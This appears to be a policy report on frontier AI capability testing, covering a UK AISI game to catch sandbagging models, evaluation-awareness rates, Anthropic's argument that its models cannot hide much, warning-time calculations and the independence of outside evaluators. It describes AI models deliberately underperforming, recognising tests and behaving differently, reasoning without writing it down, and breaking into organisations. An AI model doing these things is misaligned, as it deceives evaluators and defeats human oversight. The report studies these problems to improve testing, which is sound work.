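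Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, turned this method into a contest. One group of three or four people built five models, and another group had to work out which were sandbagging. In the final game, two of the five were sandbagging. The builders had made both by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the answers of a much smaller one. One, Cedar, sandbagged on almost everything, and the other, Oak, only on hacking challenges.

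The builders also gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the testers. Baobab, an ordinary model, used too many double negatives, and so did Oak. Maple, also ordinary, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They accused all three ordinary models and cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they could also train the models.

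| Round | Testers' working hours | Sandbaggers caught | Ordinary models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, with simpler models | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 80 more | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they closely resembled those of a real small model. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores, but double negatives also produced high scores, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The testers were also suspicious of Yew because it was weaker than they expected for a model of its size, although it was performing as well as it could.

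Training worked much better. After being trained on one correct example of a task, Cedar performed better on that kind of task than it did with its password. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, whereas its password raised it by only 13. Training had recovered all of the hidden ability in both models, and it probably gave Oak some new ability too.

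Two weaker kinds of training were less reliable. Training on a different task usually brought out Cedar's abilities but didn't work on Oak, which held back very selectively. Training the models not to refuse didn't recover any abilities from either. A developer therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model is showing its full ability.

The testers did badly at the contest partly because they had to identify which models were sandbagging. Ordinary models also improved after training, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A red team looking for dangerous capabilities has an easier job, because it only needs to find out how capable the model is after training, whether or not the model was hiding anything before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train their models on the kind of task being tested, as a precaution.

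Two recoveries out of two is encouraging but limited evidence. A method that worked on only half of such models would still succeed on both about a quarter of the time. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals, since a model with a reason to hold back might resist the training. All the tasks had clear right answers, but a plan for a biological weapon doesn't have one, so testers would find it harder to write the correct example and to notice that the model had improved.

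In these games, the team never caught more than half of the models that were sandbagging. With a detection rate that low, finding no sandbagging gives little reassurance about a model that experts already suspect.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model can sandbag strategically only if it recognizes, or at least suspects, that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. They can also show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. According to IAPS, Apollo found that leading models could reliably distinguish tests from real use.

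Models have been voicing awareness of being tested more often. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

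OpenAI tried to make a test that was harder to recognise. It took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra continue from there with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test when doing real work.

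The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real conversation out of each pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. But Sol may notice less than Astra. Real work is also easier to imitate in office coding, where OpenAI has plenty of examples, than in weapons development.

Counts like these miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down, so a model that wrote nothing would have a count of zero, whatever it had noticed. OpenAI found that Astra tended to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol.

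Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Astra's scores on some of the biology tests also fell slightly. Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, though more as a general concern than because of those scores. Sandbagging could produce such a small drop, but so could refusals, chance or a slightly weaker model, and a reader can't tell which from the published scores.

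Evaluation awareness undermines capability tests less than it undermines tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, so its good behaviour proves little. But it can't break into a hardened browser just by recognising the test, so a successful break-in is still evidence of the capability, and only failures become harder to interpret.

### Anthropic's case that its models can't hide much

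In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to assess and control them. The argument applied to Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2, as they stood in mid-July. Anthropic was mainly concerned with sabotage inside the company, but a model that can't fool those checks would also have trouble hiding a dangerous skill during a test.

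To act in secret, a model would need to plan without writing the plan down, leave incriminating thoughts out of any reasoning it does write, and make its actions look innocent. It would also need to act only at well-chosen moments, since acting constantly would give testers many chances to notice. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has evidence that its models are bad at all of these.

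Much of the rest of Anthropic's case depends on this claim, because the company treated the lack of any sign of severe hidden misalignment as evidence that there was none. That inference works only if the models couldn't have hidden the signs. Anthropic acknowledged that it might have misjudged their covert abilities, and that many of its other conclusions would fail if it had. It also limited its conclusions to the models it had at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

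Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but isn't impressed by the evidence, because it comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise those evaluations and do badly on them too, so the results would look just as reassuring. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic didn't notice its models breaking into real organisations until it reviewed old transcripts, even though those models weren't trying to hide.

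A model skilled at concealment could hide that skill from a red team, but it can't easily have done so from the start of its development. Anthropic can also compare each model with weaker ones it has studied for longer, which is reassuring as long as covert abilities grow gradually.

UK AISI tested how hard a maths problem OpenAI's models could solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra, the next model, did as well on problems that would take 30.9 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and skill at competition maths isn't the same as skill at plotting. But Anthropic's argument depends partly on its models lacking the ability to reason without writing, and that ability seems to have grown more than eightfold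 in one generation of OpenAI's models. Anthropic would need to make its argument again for each new model.

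## Can testing give warning before a threshold is reached?

If a developer waits until a finished model shows a dangerous capability, it has to build its protections while the danger already exists, as OpenAI did with Astra. Any earlier warning has to come from weaker models. To get it, developers test for easier versions of the dangerous skill, set alarms below the real threshold, test models still in training, and track trends.

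### Signs in weaker models

A precursor is an easier skill that a dangerous capability depends on. A model that can't spot a mistake in a routine laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, so failing the easier test suggests the model is some distance from the threshold. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests what a model knows about them. Anthropic used to judge autonomy using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

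Testing each step of an attack separately can reveal progress that testing only the full attack would hide. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on UK AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see a sudden leap, although the model's success rate at each step had risen by nine percentage points.

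Precursor tests give false reassurance if an attacker can get the missing skill from an accomplice or another program. Models also tend to pass the easy tests long before they become dangerous, and after that the tests can't show how close a model is to the threshold. Astra has already passed most of OpenAI's tests of laboratory knowledge.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the policy with the most explicit safety margin. Its "alert thresholds" should trigger early enough that no model reaches the real threshold before the next full assessment. OpenAI's indicative thresholds instead mark the score at which a model may already have reached a dangerous level, so they give advance warning only if OpenAI sets them low. For AI that speeds up AI research, though, OpenAI treats its High level as an early milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the security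 it will need at the Critical level.

When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, staff assess how close it is to the real threshold, with outside experts if needed. If they conclude that it is still far away, they may change the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has proved too easy, but a company in a hurry could also raise the alert threshold every time a model reached it. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* was similarly flexible. If a model reached the alert threshold before protections were ready, Google could pause or use more precise tests.

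Developers can also test a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that is still in training. OpenAI promises to do so if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A checkpoint that succeeds at a dangerous task gives warning, but failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because partly trained models often can't demonstrate capabilities they have. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI was still developing the framework.

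Forecasting from trends has proved harder than Anthropic first hoped. Its original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

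Even a reliable sixfold buffer might not last long. Anthropic illustrates one of its thresholds with a ninefold yearly increase in effective scale, which counts both extra computing and better algorithms. At that rate, the buffer would last about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic's example equates with an 81-fold yearly increase, it would last about five.

### When three companies test

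For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts agreed most with checking whether a system has exceeded a threshold before deployment, and least with checking before training. The three companies' policies all provide for checks around release, but they differ on what happens earlier and later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
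|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Main schedule | Automated tests before each covered deployment | A report on risks every three to six months | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release |
| Extra checks | When new features or access make the old assessment out of date | When it releases a significantly more capable model | When a later version is materially more capable |
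| Unfinished models | A chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | No fixed schedule | Various checkpoints, after a post-training run |
| Before internal use | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | No fixed requirement | No fixed requirement |

Anthropic's deadlines are for publishing its analysis, so it may well test more often. For a model in internal use, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could add significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgement, which could be long after staff began using the model. The rule also doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside reading by the governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the coverage of internal models as depending on Anthropic's own determination.

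Google allows internal use of a model that has crossed a misuse threshold as long as the weights are secure enough. It does not have to show that the model's safeguards against misuse are adequate until it releases the model externally. This is reasonable if the danger comes from customers, but it gives less protection against a malicious employee. For models that could automate AI research, Google also requires adequate safeguards before "high-risk" internal use.

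External safety tests have not always finished before a company's own staff began using a model widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said outsiders had finished testing for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence before broad internal use. Another said external safety tests had finished only afterwards.

Testing before internal use can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and given to a limited group inside the company. It failed in ways the earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group. The failures involved unwanted behaviour, not a newly found weapons or hacking capability, but a small internal trial can be a further test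 for both if the company is ready to stop it.

### How much warning is left?

A rough calculation shows how the schedule of tests affects the warning a developer gets:

Warning time = doubling time × doublings left − interval between tests − time needed to respond

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks.

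Suppose the best model were two doublings short of a capability threshold on that scale, meaning that it could handle tasks a quarter as long as those at the threshold. At METR's rate, a model would reach the threshold in 7.2 months. A developer that tested every three months, and had last tested just before models got that close, might not notice for another three months. If it then took two months to put protections in place, it would finish 2.2 months before a model reached the threshold.

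| Case | Months to threshold | Between tests | To respond | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 7.2 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Tests every six months | 7.2 | 6 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Seven months to respond | 7.2 | 3 | 7 | −2.8 |
| A jump seven months ahead of trend | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | −4.8 |

A negative number means that the protections would arrive too late. All of the cases are plausible. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That month it also described its planned ASL-3 protections, which it put into use seven months later. The jump in the last row is about as large as the one that the research group Epoch AI estimated in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws.

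Testing more often helps only to a limited extent. Monthly tests would add two months of warning in the starting example, which is useful but not enough to cover a seven-month jump. They would also give testers less time to draw out each model's abilities. Anthropic had that trade-off in mind when it lengthened its interval.

A developer can also use the formula to decide where to set the alarm. Allowing for three months between tests and two months to respond takes a margin of about 1.4 doublings, so the alarm should go off at 38% of the threshold. Allowing for a seven-month jump as well takes 3.3 doublings, which puts the alarm at about 10%. On the normal trend, that alarm would go off a year before any model reached the threshold, and the developer would have to decide how much to spend on a danger that far away.

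This is only an illustration, because real thresholds seldom lie on one measurable scale. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a model from being able to "functionally substitute" for a leading weapons specialist, and longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous. The doubling time may also change while the developer is preparing. Faster progress still leaves developers less warning unless they test sooner, respond faster or set their alarms to trigger at a lower level of capability.

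### Acting when nobody can rule it out

Developers can gain time by acting before they have proof that a model has a dangerous capability. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer applies the protections for that capability unless it can show that the model lacks it.

On the same imaginary scale, suppose testers can measure a model's capability only to within one doubling in either direction. If they act when their best estimate reaches the threshold, they will be late about half the time. They would act 3.6 months earlier if they went by the top of their range instead. But that extra time comes from uncertainty, so less precise tests would trigger action earlier and cause more false alarms.

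Anthropic used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. It could do this because it had started preparing months before. Its October 2024 plan already described four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and procedures for responding to new jailbreaks. The policy also let Anthropic use interim measures if it couldn't put the full protections in place immediately.

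Anthropic also made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet that month. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Even so, a company that relaxes a security requirement just as it comes into force partly solves its timing problem by changing the requirement instead of improving its security.

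OpenAI's handling of biology is a better example of advance warning. According to METR, OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, and classed this as medium risk. It later described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI says that in June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold, and that it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. It has since treated models as High in biology as a precaution. The graded levels helped because weaker models had reached the lower levels first.

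Neither company has shown that its precaution was necessary. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues does not settle whether the alarms were false. Since missing a dangerous capability could have contributed to a catastrophe, the precaution was sensible, particularly as Anthropic could still release the model.

The burden grows when a company applies the rule to many models or in more areas. Biology filters as broad as Fable 5's at launch turn away legitimate researchers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it reports "great cost and delays" from its tighter security after the Hugging Face break-in. Its suspicion about Astra proved right, and it acted 25 days earlier than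 if it had waited for its final verdict.

Repeated warnings can also become less informative. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic was still saying that a much stronger model "may" cross its lower biological threshold. Once every new model carries the same precautionary label, neither the public nor the company's own staff can use it to tell which release deserves more concern. A developer can limit this problem by using the time gained from these precautions to run better tests, then either confirming the danger or lifting some of the restrictions.

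Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating AI research, but concluded in February 2026 that the model was below it. The company had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the safety analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to determine exactly where the model was relative to the threshold.

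### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

When capabilities improve gradually, repeated negative verdicts can look more reassuring than they are. After reading the biology results for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz expected that some later model would turn out to have made a step change, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The argument is strongest where a verdict depends on a few persistent weaknesses, as Anthropic's verdicts on biology do. If a better model, or even a better way of using an existing one, got around those weaknesses, the plans could improve quickly. Earlier scores would show that the weaknesses had persisted, but not how hard they were to fix.

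Anthropic wrote in 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, so the lack of a firm buffer posed little risk for the time being, though quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Google's approach is to test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the pace of progress makes its margin too small. This works if progress speeds up for long enough to notice, but not if capabilities jump between two tests.

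The developers' best reply is that they don't need to predict when a model will cross a threshold if the protections are already in place. If Anthropic's next model unexpectedly crossed the upper biological threshold, the wider restrictions that the company already applies to its strongest models would still apply to customers. This is a good answer to public misuse, provided the safeguards would still work on the stronger model, but a weaker one to theft of the weights or to a model that acts dangerously during its own tests.

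The strongest support for Mowshowitz's doubt comes from cybersecurity, where the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave little sign of how capable Astra would be. OpenAI's April 2025 policy didn't specify the protections that a Critical model would need, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model got that far. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after first saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still promising to revise the policy. Measuring the capability before release was useful, but it didn't provide the early warning that OpenAI had assumed in its policy.

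### Gains after the tests end

A released model can become more capable without further training by its developer. Users find better prompts, connect it to new tools, or write software that lets it work longer and check its own results. If such an improvement amounted to one doubling on METR's scale, a model cleared with a margin of one doubling would reach the threshold without a new release to prompt a test.

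OpenAI therefore promises to keep track of new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and to reassess its evaluations as needed. Its policy also calls for a new review when the company itself changes the conditions, for example by letting customers retrain a model or adding a significant feature. A tool built by an outsider does not automatically trigger a review, so somebody at OpenAI has to notice the tool and decide that it matters.

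Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the problem by testing models with the kinds of supporting software and extra computing power that people are likely to use later. It also learns from monitoring models after release. Testers can allow for tools they expect, but an unexpected tool may remove a model's remaining weakness.

Anthropic's regular reports have an advantage here because they cover every publicly available model, including those that haven't changed since the last report. A model that looked safe in January should be covered again by July, when the company can take account of what users have learned to do with it. But if a new tool appeared just after one report, up to six months could pass before the next. At METR's rate, new models would go through one and two-thirds doublings in that time, so the staff who should be re-examining the old model may well be busy testing its successor.

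## How can outsiders tell whether a red team's report deserves trust?

Most people outside an AI company can't rerun its red team's tests because they don't have the helpful-only model, and in biology they shouldn't have the prompts either. They have to judge the work from a written report, which the developer often publishes itself, even when outsiders did the testing.

In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They found that red-teaming exercises often had vague aims and differed in what they tested, who took part and how the results were used. They thought red teaming could be useful, but objected to companies and governments offering it as an answer to every risk.

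Critics give several reasons to doubt a red team's report. If the aim is vague, almost any result can count as a success. A company can publish the flattering results and withhold the others. Without an agreed standard, two exercises both called red teaming may have little in common. And usually nobody outside the company can make it act on a bad result.

Spelda and Stritecky go further, arguing that people came to accept companies' safety claims because they saw the companies go through the routine of testing, even though the tests couldn't provide the guarantees policymakers wanted. In their account, companies tacitly admit the tests' shortcomings, announce research to address them, and keep building.

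Events in 2026 are reasonable evidence against the complaint about consequences. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development after its experts' tests, and it changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found weak refusals. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. A company that tested only for appearances would have little reason to take these steps. But the public knows about these cases because the companies or their testers described them, and a bad result that a company ignored would be much less likely to appear in a system card.

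The complaints about standards and selective publication still hold. OpenAI mentioned "several" long hacking tests of Astra but gave results for two. Anthropic hasn't published the expert ratings that would put a model over its upper biological threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results.

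Selective publication can badly mislead readers even if every published word is true. Suppose a company gives a dangerous model to four independent teams, each with a 70% chance of noticing the danger. Any one team has a 30% chance of missing it, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four will. If the company can choose which report to publish, it will usually have a clean one.

### What a report should disclose

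| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | "No serious help" means little unless the reader knows who needed help and with what |
| Team and skills | People without the right specialism may not recognise a dangerous answer |
| Hours | Finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month |
| Access | Filters and refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
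| Model version | An early snapshot may be weaker than the model that customers get |
| Elicitation effort | Poor prompts, missing tools or a short time limit make a model look weak |
| Grading rules set in advance | Otherwise the company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results |
| Comparison group | An expert might have done just as well with a search engine |
| What the team didn't test | Readers tend to take silence for an all-clear |
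| Who could edit the report | A company may remove or soften the findings that matter most |
| What followed | A finding protects nobody unless somebody acts on it |

A strong answer on one item can't always make up for a weak answer on another. If the model refused most of the questions, for example, more hours and better experts would mainly produce more refusals. When a red team found nothing dangerous, a good first check is therefore what access the team had to the model. The grading and the comparison group matter more when the team did find a danger, because they help show whether it was a false alarm.

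Anthropic did well on several of these items when it described its biology and chemistry red team for Mythos 5.1. It disclosed the threshold at issue, the experts' access, their rating scales and disagreements, their use of an earlier snapshot, and the protections it applied afterwards.

One gap is the size of the team, which even MCNAIR, the outside reviewer, could only estimate. Anthropic suspected that the snapshot had worse judgement than the finished model, but readers can't tell from this how far to adjust the ratings. The experts judged for themselves how much the model had helped them, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a second group working without it. Nobody tested whether the model could help with hands-on laboratory work.

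A less obvious problem with the ratings is that each expert rated their own work with the model. When the chemists disagreed, a reader couldn't tell whether the one who gave the model a 0 was a stricter grader or had got worse answers. Anthropic could have told these explanations apart with little extra work by having the chemists rate each other's transcripts too.

### A standard for benchmarks

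The most detailed reporting standard in this area, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test relates to and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The developer also gives the number of questions, shows an example question with a response, and explains how it developed the grading criteria. If people graded the responses, it describes them and reports how often they agreed. If a model did, it states whether it compared the model's grades with another grader's.

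The developer also names the exact version it tested, the safeguards that were active and the methods it used to draw out the model's ability. It reports the uncertainty in the scores and compares them with human performance, or explains why it can't. These details would reveal when a company has published results only for models with their safeguards already on, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues criticise.

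The last requirements concern interpretation. Developers should state what evidence would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they committed to that standard before testing. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future, report any notable disagreements, and disclose how long they had to consider the results before release. Readers can learn from the length of that period, as they could from the short gap before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch.

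STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a perfect description of a badly designed test. Readers would at least have a chance of noticing the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues treat red teaming as a separate method but say that many of the same considerations apply to it. Red teaming needs more disclosure because it has no fixed list of questions. If a developer reports that a model answered 60 questions five times each, a reader knows most of what happened. If it reports that six virologists spent 40 hours with the model, the reader doesn't know what they asked, which leads they dropped, or how many of the good ideas came from the virologists. A red-team report therefore needs the written brief, a summary of the routes the experts pursued, and a record of the help they gave the model. Another team can't repeat the conversations exactly, but it could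 start from the same brief and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

### Who gets to edit the evaluators?

The terms of outside evaluation can differ greatly even between the same two organisations, as they did in METR's work on Anthropic's models in 2026. METR mostly assessed automated AI research and misalignment rather than doing weapons red teaming, but any outside tester who needs a company's cooperation has similar problems.

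In November, METR (2026) opened its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 with a note on independence. Anthropic hadn't paid for the work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which came from Anthropic's system card. METR's approval means it stood behind the final text, but readers can't tell from that what Anthropic changed or whether METR gave up a sentence it wanted to keep. Publishing the original draft alongside the final text would show both, except for any passages that had to stay secret.

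An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company for information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic and on its own earlier research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had ten business days of access. METR disclosed all this, and in its summary on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) warned that it wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. A reader who saw only that "METR evaluated the model" could easily assume that METR had done more than this.

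Outside reviewers can still catch mistakes that ordinary readers would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

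METR's next reviews covered Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none affected their conclusions.

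METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's argument, which it called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

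Even if a company never uses its veto over a review, the reviewer may soften a draft to avoid provoking it. If a company did block a review, the public might never hear of it. Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's later work to follow different terms.

Those terms were already changing. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wanted evaluators to see material it couldn't safely publish and then share their reasoned conclusions. It also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

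The first big result came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen far more than it did for its spring report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but readers were less able to check its work. In that earlier report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had stated that, with any exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

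Even a small omission from a public report can matter. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but did not reveal how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

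Some critics doubt that METR can be a check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

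Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop a release. METR has said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. But its ties to Anthropic haven't kept it from publishing unwelcome findings, and a record of such findings is better evidence of independence than a declaration of independence. The record would be stronger evidence if the public could be sure that no company had ever suppressed a finding.

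Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' verdict. This would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and acknowledges that even there METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

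### What companies have promised

A reader can also compare a report with the developer's own safety policy, but that doesn't help much if the policy promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

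Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which the study links with open-ended red teaming. They mostly promised to test for dangers they had already listed, such as biological weapons and hacking. A company could keep all of those promises without ever asking an outside team to search for new dangers.

These scores measure companies' written commitments at the time. OpenAI has used open-ended briefs for years, so a company with a low score may still do such work without having committed to it. Anthropic and Google have also since revised their policies. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't simply the result of impossible criteria.

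### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to test their models, while the American state laws mostly require companies to publish their testing policies and follow them.

| Law | Testing | Publication and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies must test the most capable general-purpose models, including with adversarial testing; the code usually also calls for outside evaluators | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where the risks make them necessary |
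| California's SB 53 | The law prescribes no particular test, but large developers must follow their own policies | The policy; summaries of risk assessments for new frontier models; serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly what the developer's own policy promises | The policy; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The policy and incident reports |

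The AI Act applies its testing duty to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. The code allows exceptions to outside evaluation, for example if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. Two companies could therefore give their testers very different access and both claim to comply.

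In California, a large developer must disclose how much it involved outside evaluators in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's law also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

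Laws of this kind give companies a reason to promise less, because a specific commitment, such as 500 hours of outside red teaming, is much easier to break than a vague one, such as "appropriate testing". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that, alongside its main policy, Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding about internal use of its models. He also objects that the main policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

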